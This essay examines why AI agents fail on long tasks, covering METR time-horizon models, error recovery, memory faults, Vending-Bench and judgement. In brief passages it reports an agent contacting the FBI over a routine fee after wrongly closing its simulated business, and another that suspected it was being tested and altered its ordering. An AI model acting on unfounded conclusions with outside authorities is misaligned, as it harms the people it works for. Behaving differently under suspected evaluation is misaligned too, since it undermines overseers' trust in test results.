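The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same reasoning to METR's 170 tasks, but measured length in human time instead of steps. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, which means that its chance of fatal failure in the next minute of human work is the same however far it has already got. Radioactive atoms decay in this way, so each agent would have a half-life, equal to its 50% time horizon *h*:

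$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-t/h}$$

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Counting an hour's work as six ten-minute tasks instead of one task doesn't change the probability, which depends only on the total time.

Ord drew these exponential curves over METR's plots for six agents and judged that they fit about as well as METR's own, better for some agents and worse for others. Ord did not run a formal statistical comparison. METR's curve has two adjustable parameters and Ord's has one, which Ord took as a reason to prefer the simpler curve. The exponential curve fit people's results less well. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would predict a success rate of about 6% on 12-hour tasks, but their actual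 rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting their mistakes, or that pooling people of different ability had distorted the curve.

The half-life model predicts that the 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, times the 50% horizon, and that the 99% horizon is 0.014 times the 50% horizon. We can test this against the figures below, which come from Ord's summary of METR's first results and from METR's November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

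| Agent | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life model | | | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 26 min | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 h 42 min | about 30 min | 0.19 |

For GPT-5, the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, and METR measured 26. All three agents fall short of the model's predictions, but they attempted largely the same tasks, so the shortfalls are not independent evidence against it. The measurements are also imprecise, with a 95% interval of 9 to 80 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 80% horizon. Also, as METR (2026) explains, the 50% and 80% horizons come from a single two-parameter curve. If an agent improves on hard tasks, the fitted curve can flatten and its 80% horizon can fall, even if it hasn't become worse at easy ones.

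The ratio also changes with the fitting method. In March 2026, METR corrected a regularization mistake in its curve-fitting. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) refits METR's older data and finds a slope for GPT-5 that implies a ratio of about 0.29, fairly close to Ord's prediction. In the newer data, which cover more tasks, nine of the ten frontier agents in Zhao's analysis have slopes that imply a ratio of 0.25 or less. The current evidence is therefore against the simple half-life, though not by a wide margin.

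### Does the hazard fall during a task?

Ord gave up the constant hazard rate in February 2026, after the researcher Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. This curve, the Weibull distribution, has the form

$$P(\text{success}) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^{k}}$$

where *λ* sets the scale and *k* sets how the hazard changes with length. If *k* is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. If *k* is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, and if it is above 1, the hazard rises. In Hamilton's fits, *k* was below 1 for every agent. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, puts it at about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for people. Newer agents had a lower hazard overall, but *k* had hardly changed over the years.

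The choice of curve greatly affects estimates of high reliability. An agent with GPT-5's 50% horizon would have a 99% horizon of about two minutes under a constant hazard, but only about seven seconds if *k* is 0.6. Hamilton found that METR's curve fit the data slightly better than the Weibull, and Ord notes that METR's curve gives 99% horizons about 20 times longer. METR says nobody can fit 99% horizons with existing benchmarks, because this would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths and almost no faulty tasks.

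A falling hazard could mean that an agent which has survived the first hour has understood the task and will probably finish. But it can also result from mixing easy and hard tasks, even if each task has a constant hazard. If half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of eight hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes, 42% of attempts fail in the first hour. Of those that survive, 23% fail in the second hour, and 13% of the remainder fail in the third. The hazard falls because most attempts at hard tasks fail early, so the surviving attempts are mostly at easy tasks.

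Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the original half-life proposal. Zhao proves a stronger result, that a success curve of METR's type can never show that the hazard falls within a task. If the curve's slope *β* is below 1, constant, falling and rising hazards can all produce the same curve, given a suitable mixture of easy and hard tasks. If *β* is exactly 1, the hazard could be constant or rising, but not falling. Collecting more tasks would not resolve the ambiguity, because agents have to attempt the same tasks more than once to distinguish these cases.

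### What happens when an agent tries again

METR runs each agent several times on each task, and the results suggest that random slips are not the main cause of failure. For example, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third of the tasks that take 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

If the half-life model held for each task, GPT-5's chance of success would range from 63% on the shortest of these tasks to 40% on the longest. METR usually runs each task six times. At those success rates, six independent attempts would all have the same result less than 7% of the time. METR found that all the attempts had the same result on about two thirds of the tasks.

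The pattern extends beyond GPT-5. Nguyen and Fithian found, in a result that Zhao cites, that 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs were unanimous, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. (The expected figure is already high because many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given agent.)

A random slip should be as likely in an easy task as in a hard one of the same length, and a second attempt should often avoid it. Consistent failure suggests that something about the task makes the agent fail every time. Keeping the half-life model would mean giving each task its own half-life. A two-hour task would need a half-life of about 79 hours to have a 90% chance of six successes in a row, and about 20 minutes to have a 90% chance of six failures. Length can't explain a difference of more than 200 times between tasks that take people equally long.

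This result does not show why the agent fails. A step it can't do would produce six failures, but so would a misleading instruction that leads it to the same bad subgoals every time. Small errors could still matter on the remaining third of tasks, where the agent can succeed but doesn't always. On those tasks, better step accuracy or trying again would help.

Zhao uses the agreement between runs to estimate how much tasks differ in difficulty, then asks how quickly success would fall with length for equally difficult tasks. Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling hazard in any of the main analyses. In the basic version, the hazard appeared to rise for all five frontier agents in the older data and nine of ten in the newer data, but this result is not robust. The count in the newer data fell from nine to six when Zhao weighted every task equally, and to zero when Zhao included only tasks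 whose length METR had measured by timing people rather than estimated.

### The same steps inside a longer task

Zhao's estimates, like Hamilton's, describe what happens during a task only if the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. METR's data can't test this assumption, because each task has only one length. Zhao therefore built an artificial task whose length can be changed. The model starts with a number and updates it repeatedly, each time multiplying by one listed value and adding another. The first 24 steps of the 48-step version are identical to the whole 24-step version.

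Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 when the task had 48 steps. In a later version of the experiment, its error rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% if the task ended at step 24 and 13.4% if it continued to step 48. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, had a success rate on the first 48 steps that was 31.5 percentage points lower when the task was 96 steps long.

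The longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the effect in Qwen3-8B and about half of it in gpt-oss-20b. For Qwen3-8B, they added 144 tokens, far too few to strain its context window. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value at step 24 and set the remaining steps as a new task, its error rate returned to the level of the short task.

These are two modest models doing arithmetic without tools, so the size of the effect may differ for agents. But *p* was clearly not constant here, because the total length of the task changed the difficulty of individual steps. This makes long tasks harder than *p*<sup>*t*</sup> would suggest. Sinha and colleagues also found that step accuracy falls as a task proceeds, partly because models make more errors after seeing their own earlier ones (self-conditioning).

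### How recovery changes the curve

The assumption that agents can't recover matters even more. Miranda proposes replacing it with a model that has two states, on track and off track. At each step, an agent that is on track makes an error with probability *e* and goes off track. An agent that is off track notices the problem and repairs it with probability *r*. It succeeds if it is on track at the end. Its chance of being on track after the next step is then

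$$q_{t+1} = (1-e)\,q_t + r\,(1-q_t)$$

and if it starts on track, the solution is

$$q_t = \frac{r}{e+r} + \frac{e}{e+r}\,(1-e-r)^{t}$$

This reduces to the original formula when *r* is zero. When *r* is above zero, the second term shrinks toward zero but the first remains, so success levels off instead of falling to zero. The table shows an agent that makes an error on 1% of steps.

| Chance of repair per step | Success after 69 steps | Success after 693 steps |
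|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 62% | 50% |
| 5% | 84% | 83% |
| 20% | 95% | 95% |

If an agent is as likely to repair an error as to make one at each step, its success rate never falls below 50%, so its 50% horizon is infinite. An agent could achieve the modest repair rate in the last row by noticing half of its outstanding errors at each step and fixing 40% of those.

This version overestimates success, because some errors are permanent. If the migration agent deletes the only backup and then corrupts the orders, noticing the mistake won't bring the data back. If one error in ten is permanent and the agent repairs the others at 20% per step, success again falls towards zero, but slowly, and the 50% length is about 680 steps instead of 69. Once an agent can repair ordinary errors, the length of task it can complete depends mostly on how often it makes a permanent one.

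Recovery also changes what decomposition can do. Under *p*<sup>*t*</sup>, dividing a task into parts has no effect by itself, because the agent still has to get every step right. An agent with 99% step accuracy completes 100 steps 37% of the time, whether they form one task or ten subtasks of ten steps. But if a reliable check follows each subtask and the agent may redo a failed one once from a clean start, its success rises to 91%. Simon's watchmaker Hora benefits for the same reason. The subgoals are useful here because they mark places to check the work and limit how much the agent has to repeat. (Having several copies of a model vote on each step is another way to catch errors.)

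The checks can come from outside the model. Miranda's example is Lean, a programming language that verifies mathematical proofs and rejects invalid steps, so the system can back up and try another. Miranda suggests testing whether the recovery model fits such systems better than (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>, but reports no results. In the migration, comparing row counts after each batch would be a similar check, though it would miss a batch with the right number of rows and the wrong contents.

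### Training agents to recover

Agents without such checks have to detect their own errors, and small models are poor at this. *ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on two benchmarks of multi-turn tool use, BFCL-v3 and τ²-bench, and used GPT-5.6 Terra to find the errors. About 84% of the trajectories contained at least one error. The agent later corrected 19% of its erroneous steps, and it corrected every error in only 14% of the trajectories with errors.

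ReflectPO is a method for training agents to recover from mistakes. It looks for two signs of trouble in an agent's ordinary attempts. Either attempts at the same task diverge and end with different rewards, or the agent loops back to an earlier situation. A stronger model writes a hint about what to reconsider, the training system restores the environment to a saved point, and the agent continues from there. If the new attempt earns a higher reward than the old one, training reinforces the new actions. The text used for this update omits the hint, so the agent has to learn to recover without it.

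In one example, a user asks the trained agent for a spending limit equivalent to 20,000 RMB. The agent converts the amount to $2,857.14 but sets the limit to 20,000. It then notices its mistake and corrects the limit.

On the two benchmarks combined, ReflectPO raised Qwen3-8B's score from 39.6 to 45.4. Reinforce++, a standard reinforcement learning method, reached 41.3, and the best of the other methods reached 42.8. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved from 33.2 to 36.6. But better recovery explains only part of the gain. The share of errors that the agent corrected was only 2.5 percentage points higher with ReflectPO than with Reinforce++, and the share of flawed trajectories that it fully corrected was 2.7 points higher. The agent also made fewer errors with ReflectPO. Nearly half of the advantage over Reinforce++ remained when Li and Cai removed the recovery attempts and kept only their more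 precise way of assigning credit to individual actions.

The results for the untrained model also suggest that many errors do no harm. On τ²-bench, 96% of its trajectories contained an error and it fully corrected only 3% of those, so about 7% of all trajectories had no uncorrected errors, yet the model scored 33.6%. Unless GPT-5.6 Terra reported many errors that weren't there, most of the successful attempts included mistakes that the agent never fixed. GPT-5.6 Terra found errors in 29% of the steps. Treating every one as fatal in *p*<sup>*t*</sup> would give a success rate of only about 3% on ten-step tasks. The formula should use the rate of fatal errors, which is much harder to measure because someone has to work out which mistakes made the task fail.

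## The case that memory fails

In the spending-limit example, the agent had already worked out the correct figure when it entered the wrong one. It could do the conversion and knew it had to set a limit, but it didn't use a number that was already in its context. On the memory view, many failures on long tasks are like this. The agent chooses sensible subgoals and can do each step, but when it reaches a step, the information it needs is missing or has no effect. Longer tasks make this more likely because they put more text between when an agent learns something and when it needs it.

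### Four memory faults

Saying that an agent forgot something, such as the rule about the payments schema in the database migration, can describe at least four faults, each with its own remedy.

The scaffold may drop this rule from the context window. If it sends the model only the latest 30,000 tokens, the prompt no longer contains the opening instruction by step 300. A larger window would fix this, and so would a scaffold that repeats the instruction at the top of every prompt.

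A summary may also weaken the rule, turning "never change the payments schema" into "take care with payments". The agent can't tell from the summary that anything is missing. A larger context window only delays the point at which the agent has to rely on a summary.

In other cases the rule is still in the context, word for word, and the agent breaks it anyway, as with the payments index from Wang and colleagues. A reminder just before a risky command might help here.

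The last fault appears only in a later session. Suppose the agent discovers, after some trouble, that a nightly reporting script reads the old database. It fixes the script and the session ends. Three months later the company asks the agent to migrate the warehouse system, which has a similar script, and the agent overlooks that script because nobody stored the lesson.

An engineer can tell the first three faults apart by reading the exact text the model received at the failing step. The rule will be missing, made vague by a summary, or fully present. The trajectory alone may not be enough, because it records everything that happened but not what the scaffold sent to the model at each step.

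### The same problem in a longer context

Failure to use information is hard to isolate, because a long task usually differs from a short one in more than length. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) removed most of the other differences in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* by taking short problems and inserting filler between the facts and the question. In one task, the facts were the values of 50 variables and the question asked for the sum of three. The other tasks came from standard tests of school mathematics, general knowledge and programming. In a separate test, two small open models had to recite the facts and the question exactly, which showed whether they could still find them.

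When filler extended the prompt to 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly, but its accuracy on them was 24.2% lower than without the filler. On problems that involved summing variables, adding about 7,000 tokens of unrelated essays lowered its accuracy from 96% to 37%. Both prompts fit within the model's 128,000-token window, so nothing had been cut from them.

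The essays might have distracted the models, so the researchers replaced them with blank space. They then masked the filler, so that the models could attend only to the facts and the question, which were now much further apart. With 30,000 masked tokens, accuracy still fell by between 7.9 and 50 points, depending on the model and task, so distraction by the filler can't explain the drop. The researchers connect it to earlier findings that training leaves models biased towards certain positions in the text.

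Larger models held up better. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 got every variable sum right with 30,000 blank tokens inserted. On school mathematics, GPT-4o lost 7 points and Gemini gained 6. A Claude model fell from 82.2% to 14.6% on the multiple-choice questions. That is below the roughly 25% expected from random guessing, so the model probably often failed to answer in the expected form. All these models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores don't show how current models would perform.

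The study's remedy is more durable. The model first copies out the relevant facts, then answers from the copy alone in a fresh context. With 26,250 tokens of essays as filler, this raised Mistral 7B's score on school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%, close to the 70.6% it scored without filler. The remedy therefore recovered most of the lost ability without making the model better at mathematics. An agent could similarly copy out the rules that apply before each destructive command and have a fresh call to the model check the command against them. This only works if the agent finds the right rules.

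A real trajectory is also harder than essays or blank space, because some of the old text is wrong. After a colleague renames a column in the migration, for example, the history contains both the old name and the new one. Chen and colleagues describe a benchmark that tests this kind of interference. Seven systems averaged 27.9% on it, and accuracy fell further as later text revised earlier facts.

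### Vending machines

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests memory over a much longer run. The agent manages a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a $2 daily fee. It finds suppliers, orders by email, sets prices and tells a sub-agent to restock the machine. Each task is easy, but a run lasts up to 2,000 messages and usually consumes about 25 million tokens. The model receives only the latest 30,000 tokens of history but can save notes in a scratchpad and two databases.

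Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in early 2025, finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs. A person who played once, for five hours, finished with $844. But in one run Sonnet sold nothing. The failure began with a mistake that many of the models made. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and on that morning Sonnet assumed the goods had arrived. They came later that day, so the restocking failed. Checking again would have solved the problem, but Sonnet declared the business closed, then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime.

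Backlund and Petersson checked whether such breakdowns coincided with a full memory:

| Model | Day memory filled | Day sales stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51 | 102 |
| o3-mini | 52 | 86 |
| GPT-4o mini | 57 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 65 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47 | 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 111 | 25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9 | 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 32 | 8 |

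The correlation between the two columns is only 0.167, and the researchers concluded that a growing context could not by itself explain the breakdowns. But without Gemini 2.0 Pro, the correlation among the other eight models is 0.81. Even that higher figure would be hard to interpret, because a model that writes a lot each day fills its memory early and also gets through fewer simulated days before it reaches the message limit.

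The dates don't rule out the loss of old information either. Long inputs should hurt performance while the context is growing, whereas text dropping out of the window should hurt it after the memory fills, and seven of the nine models stopped selling after that point. Changing the size of the memory is a better test. Backlund and Petersson gave GPT-4o mini 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens, and it did worse with more. This suggests that the agents didn't fail because their windows were too small, though the evidence comes from five runs per setting of one weak model. The delivery mistake is also evidence against lost information as the cause, because the agent had the email and misread what it implied.

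The agents had access to notes but did not always use them. Sonnet wrote a long summary of each day in its scratchpad and never reread one. The human player wrote down suppliers' addresses and account numbers.

The best current models no longer break down in this way. *Vending-Bench 2*, from Backlund and Petersson's company Andon Labs, runs for a simulated year and 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may cheat or go out of business, and the agent has better tools for notes and reminders. The best models use their tools at a steady rate all year. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports averages of $15,515 for GPT-6 Astra, $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. Better memory can't explain all of the improvement, since the models, the tools and the simulation's rules have all changed.

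The company has estimated that a good strategy would earn about $63,000 in the year, much more than models earn now. It finds that the leading models do well partly because they get good prices from suppliers. *AutoVend* (2026), a related benchmark, notes that final results alone reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed. Claude Fable 5.2 is a good example. It came only twelfth, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), but forgetting was not its problem. It suspected throughout that it was in a test, recalled details of the original Vending-Bench paper, and placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices.

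### How scaffolds manage memory

The most common remedy is to summarise. When the history approaches the limit of the window, the scaffold prompts the model to write down the goal, the decisions so far, the current state and any open problems. It then replaces the older messages with this summary and keeps the most recent ones in full. On a long task this happens many times, and a detail is lost if any one summary omits it. If each summary has a 95% chance of keeping the payments rule, the rule has about a 60% chance of surviving ten summaries. Chen and colleagues mention a method called ACON that adapts the compression to what later steps will need, because generic summaries drop details that turn out to matter.

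Summaries can help a great deal. GPT-5.6 Sol's improvement on ARC-AGI-3 is some of the best evidence for the memory view, because OpenAI changed how it handled the model's history, not the model itself.

External notes avoid repeated summarising. The agent writes a file outside its context, with entries such as "orders: batch 40 of 100" and "never change the payments schema", and reads it back when needed. The file survives any number of summaries and can outlast the session. But the agent has to write down the right things, keep them current and look them up at the right time. Large collections of notes create another problem. In a test reported by Chen and colleagues, reliability fell as irrelevant sessions built up around the useful ones, well before the store was nearly full.

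In Context-Folding, a 2025 method, the agent opens a branch for one subtask, such as copying the orders, and the commands, error messages and retries accumulate there. When the subtask is finished, the agent returns a short record, perhaps "100 batches copied, counts match, 12 rows skipped", and the scaffold removes the rest of the branch from the working context. An ordinary summary, by contrast, might interrupt the copying at batch 40 because the window was full. Folding can still lose important information, and a record that leaves out the 12 skipped rows does just as much damage as a bad summary.

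Recursive calls keep most of the input out of the context from the start. Alex Zhang, Tim Kraska and Omar Khattab proposed a version of this in 2025, called "recursive language models". The scaffold stores the long input as a variable in a programming environment. The model gets the question and writes code to inspect the input, cut it into parts, call a fresh copy of a model on each part and combine the answers. To find every query in the shop's software that touches the orders table, the agent could send each file to a separate call and collect the results, so no call has to read the whole codebase. This works well when the parts can be handled independently. If one file builds part of a query and another completes it, the main model has to work out that the two belong together, which is a decomposition problem.

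### HiAgent

Subgoals can also organise an agent's memory throughout a task. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025) observe in *HiAgent* that agents usually carry their whole history of actions and results into every step. Their scaffold stores this history by subgoal.

The model first writes a subgoal, then works towards it with every action and result for that subgoal in its context. When the model judges that it has reached the subgoal, a summariser (the same model in these experiments) condenses the actions and results into a short summary, including whether the subgoal succeeded. The scaffold then hides the details, leaving only the subgoal and the summary, and the model writes the next subgoal. If it later needs the details of an old subgoal, for example to find out why something failed, it can call a retrieval function to restore them.

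Hu and colleagues compared HiAgent with a standard agent that keeps everything. Both used GPT-4 Turbo, with a limit of 30 steps per task.

| Task | Standard agent | HiAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 30% | 60% |
| Gripper (moving objects between rooms) | 50% | 50% |
| Tyreworld (changing a tyre) | 10% | 60% |
| Barman (mixing cocktails) | 10% | 30% |
| Jericho (text adventures) | 5% | 10% |
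| Average success | 21% | 42% |

HiAgent also took 3.8 fewer steps on average and used 35% less context. After 20 steps in Blocksworld, the environment accepted fewer than 10% of the standard agent's actions. For HiAgent, the share stayed above 80% even late in a run. These histories were far too short to fill GPT-4 Turbo's context window, so the standard agent still had all the information but used it badly.

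Decomposition could still explain the result, since HiAgent makes the model state subgoals and the standard agent doesn't. Hu and colleagues tested this on Tyreworld by adding an agent that states subgoals but keeps its full history. They also tested versions of HiAgent with parts removed. "Progress" in the table is the average share of a task's conditions that the agent met.

| Agent on Tyreworld | Success | Progress |
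|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10% | 39.3% |
| Subgoals with full history | 40% | 67.4% |
| HiAgent without summaries or retrieval | 30% | 62.4% |
| HiAgent without summaries | 30% | 68.2% |
| HiAgent without retrieval | 50% | 76.9% |
| Complete HiAgent | 60% | 75.8% |

Stating subgoals accounts for 30 of the 50 points that HiAgent gained, and managing the history accounts for the other 20. On this task, then, most of the improvement came before anyone touched the memory. Hiding old details was not enough to help, either. When the scaffold replaced each summary with the result of the last action and offered no retrieval, the agent did slightly worse than one that kept everything. The benefit came from good summaries. (These differences are small in absolute terms. Every success rate is a multiple of 10%, which suggests that there were about ten problems, so 20 points may be two of them.)

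The experiment also lacks an agent that summarises its history every few steps without stating subgoals. If that agent matched HiAgent, the subgoals would matter only as convenient places to cut the history. If it did much worse, the subgoals would also be helping in some other way, perhaps by guiding what the summariser keeps. HiAgent shows that decomposition can improve memory, and that an agent with subgoals still gains from having less history in view. It doesn't show whether decomposition or memory limits today's agents, and the model it tested, GPT-4 Turbo, is now very old.

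### Learning on the job

Everything so far concerns memory within a single attempt, but some people think the deeper problem is that models don't learn from one job to the next. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, made this argument in a June 2025 essay, *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner*. He had spent about 100 hours trying to get language models to help with tasks such as rewriting transcripts. Their work was passable at first, but feedback didn't improve it over the following months the way it would improve a human editor's.

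Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. After each failure, the teacher writes instructions for the next student, who has to play from them alone, and no instructions would be good enough. Patel argues that people are useful at work less because of raw intelligence than because they build up context, study their own failures and pick up small improvements.

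METR found that the maintainers of its code worked 5 to 18 times faster than outside contractors. The maintainers may also have been better programmers, but much of the gap probably comes from knowing the system. An agent that stores nothing starts each session without that knowledge, as a new contractor would.

One reply is that the context window can do this job. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Patel in a 2026 interview that learning on the job might not be necessary. Models have broad knowledge from training, and a window of a million tokens holds as much text as a person could read in days or weeks. But the experiments above suggest that a model may not use all the text that fits in its window.

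Another reply is that agents can store lessons as text or code. Chen and colleagues give the example of Voyager, an agent that built a library of working skills in Minecraft and reused them in later tasks. In software, a short note can convey most of a lesson. The note "Look for nightly scripts that read the old database" would have prevented the failure in the warehouse migration. Patel anticipated this reply and conceded that notes may work for programming, which is mostly text already, but expected them to be brittle elsewhere. A sense of which jokes an editor's audience will like is much harder to write down.

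Developers could also train the lessons into the model's weights. This would most closely match human learning, but Chen and colleagues point out that the weights are the hardest kind of memory to inspect or correct.

Patel's argument is strongest for jobs that last months. It explains much less about why an agent fails at an eight-hour, single-session task. Time horizons have kept growing even though the models' weights do not change as they work, so a lack of lasting learning has not yet stopped agents from handling longer single-session tasks.

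### Where bookkeeping ends and memory begins

Keeping track of subgoals depends on memory, so the same failed run can be attributed to either decomposition or memory. Suppose the migration ends with the nightly reporting script still reading the old database. If the agent never listed the script, decomposition failed. If it wrote "update the reporting script" at step 5 and a summary dropped the line at step 150, memory failed. In the second case the plan was right, and an agent with a better plan could have lost the same line.

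A good test is to restore the lost line, in the agent's own words, at step 150 and rerun the rest of the task. If the agent now updates the script, the problem was memory. If it does so only after an engineer adds a subgoal that the agent never wrote, the problem was decomposition.

Some bookkeeping errors come from neither poor decomposition nor lost memory. The vending agents had the right subgoal, to get stock into the machine, and they had the supplier's email, but they wrongly concluded that the goods had arrived. An agent makes the same kind of mistake if it announces that a migration is finished at batch 40 because the last command returned no error. A checklist would only record the mistake unless the agent compared the row counts before ticking anything off.

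The hardest cases are subgoals that come up during the work. Suppose the agent notices duplicate customer records at step 80, which have to be merged before the switch-over. By step 200 that observation has dropped out of its context, and the agent never adds the merge as a subgoal. Strictly, this is a decomposition fault, because the agent never chose the subgoal, but forgetting caused it. Restoring the observation without the subgoal would show whether the agent can work out the subgoal itself.

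## The case that hard steps and poor judgement are the limit

An agent can remember the duplicate customers, put the merge on its list and still get it wrong. Suppose two records share an email address but have different surnames and delivery addresses. They could belong to one person who married and moved, or to two relatives who share an account. A wrong merge mixes up two people's orders. The agent already has the right subgoal and both records, so a better plan or memory wouldn't help it make the decision. On this view, agents fail at long tasks mainly because a longer task is more likely to contain a step like this one.

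### The hardest step in the task

Suppose an agent can't do 1% of the steps in some kind of work and never fails at the rest. A task of *t* steps contains no impossible step with probability 0.99<sup>*t*</sup>, so the agent completes about half of all 69-step tasks. An agent that can do every step but fails at random on 1% of them completes the same share, so a plot of success rate against task length can't distinguish the two.

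Repeated attempts can distinguish an agent that slips at random from one that fails the same tasks every time. Given three tries at each 69-step task, the first agent succeeds at least once on about 87.5% of the tasks, while the second still succeeds on only half. In METR's data, runs of the same task mostly all succeed or all fail, which looks more like the second agent.

The hardest step also offers a reason why difficulty might rise with the logarithm of length, as METR's curve assumes. Suppose one step in ten is harder than level 1, one in a hundred is harder than level 2, and so on. The chance that no step in the task exceeds level *d* is then

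$$P(\text{hardest step} \le d) = (1 - 10^{-d})^{t}$$

The hardest step is typically a little above level 2 in a 100-step task and a little above level 3 in a 1,000-step task, so each tenfold increase in length adds one level. Nguyen and Fithian found roughly this relationship in METR's data, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty hardly rose. On this view, a half-hour task in that suite seldom contains a harder step than a two-minute task does. The agreement is only suggestive, because the distribution of difficulty used here is an assumption.

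Tasks that take people equally long can be much harder for agents in one field than in another, which suggests that length itself doesn't cause failure. METR reports that time horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, partly because models perceive the screen poorly. It puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen at about two minutes. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, although the price should roughly reflect the hours of work.

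These comparisons show that human time is an imperfect proxy, but they don't show that hard steps are the limit. A model that misreads one button in twenty would also have a short horizon for computer use, because its errors would compound quickly.

METR itself once leaned the other way. Its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggested that agents struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills needed for single steps, and reported that the time humans need for a task strongly predicts whether agents succeed. We would expect that correlation under either account. Whether the single steps are easy also depends on what counts as a step. In a debugging session, every command may be trivial to type, while working out which command would reveal the fault is hard.

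### Choices that look fine for weeks

A bad choice may go unnoticed for much longer than a query the model can't write, which usually fails at once with an error message. In the database migration, the agent might have to choose between switching the shop over in one night and running both databases side by side for a month. The overnight switch is simpler, and every step of it may succeed. The company discovers the mistake only when the month-end accounts don't balance, and by then the old database is gone.

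METR saw similar weaknesses in a very capable model. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tested before had solved. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR also saw it occasionally misread nuanced instructions in difficult tasks, which is a different weakness.

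The usual explanation for this pattern is training. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt, and a program can score code or a mathematical answer within seconds, but not the choice of a research direction. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that the same speed-up may not extend to tasks that are harder to check. A fourth measure, in which models work without external tools, showed no acceleration, but Epoch AI had too little early data to detect one reliably.

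GPT-5.6 Sol's proof of the cycle double cover conjecture must have included steps that few people could have found, which suggests that difficulty alone is not the limit. But nobody can check a month-long migration strategy on the day the agent chooses it the way mathematicians can check a proof line by line. The case for poor judgement is therefore now stronger than the case for steps that are hard in the ordinary sense, at least in work that a computer can check.

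### Plans that nobody wrote

A related claim is that agents need no separate machinery for decomposition because they learn it from training on whole tasks. The model attempts a task many times, and a program scores each final result. Training then makes everything the model wrote in the better attempts more likely, including its plans and its decisions to abandon them, so nobody has to label good subgoals. For example, if database migrations succeed more often when the model lists the tables before copying any data, it will learn to do so more often.

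An earlier version of this idea appears in *The Bitter Lesson*, a well-known 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, who helped create the options framework. Sutton argued that general methods that exploit more computation eventually beat systems built around people's ideas of how thinking works. Josh Tobin, who worked on OpenAI's deep research agent, applied similar reasoning to agents in a 2025 interview with Sequoia Capital. Developers often write a graph of steps by hand and let a model decide what happens at some of them. Tobin argued that such graphs fail when something unforeseen happens, and that training a model directly on the outcome works better.

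OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) describes an agent that searches the internet and does in tens of minutes what would take a person many hours. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning on difficult browsing and reasoning tasks, and says it learned to plan its searches, backtrack and react to what it found. This is evidence that planning can emerge from such training, but it doesn't show how much of the agent's performance comes from better planning rather than better searching or reading.

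DeepSeek's R1-Zero (2025) is a cleaner experiment on shorter problems. DeepSeek rewarded a model only for correct final answers and for following a format, and gave it no worked examples of good reasoning at this stage. The model's average score on a 2024 mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its answers grew longer, and it began to re-examine earlier steps and try other approaches. But contest problems have one right answer and don't require managing work over hours.

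Reinforcement learning may also have made models more likely to use plans they could already produce, instead of teaching them new ones. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that, given enough attempts per problem, models without this training solved at least as many problems as the trained ones. This fits the earlier argument that models recall many of their decompositions from text, but the study tested smaller models than today's best.

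Growth in time horizons offers indirect evidence. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 LessWrong post, predicts that the recent faster growth will end once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computation, which implies that scaling up this training has driven the faster growth. However, Greenblatt noted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025) that large increases in reinforcement learning had brought somewhat faster progress but no very large jumps.

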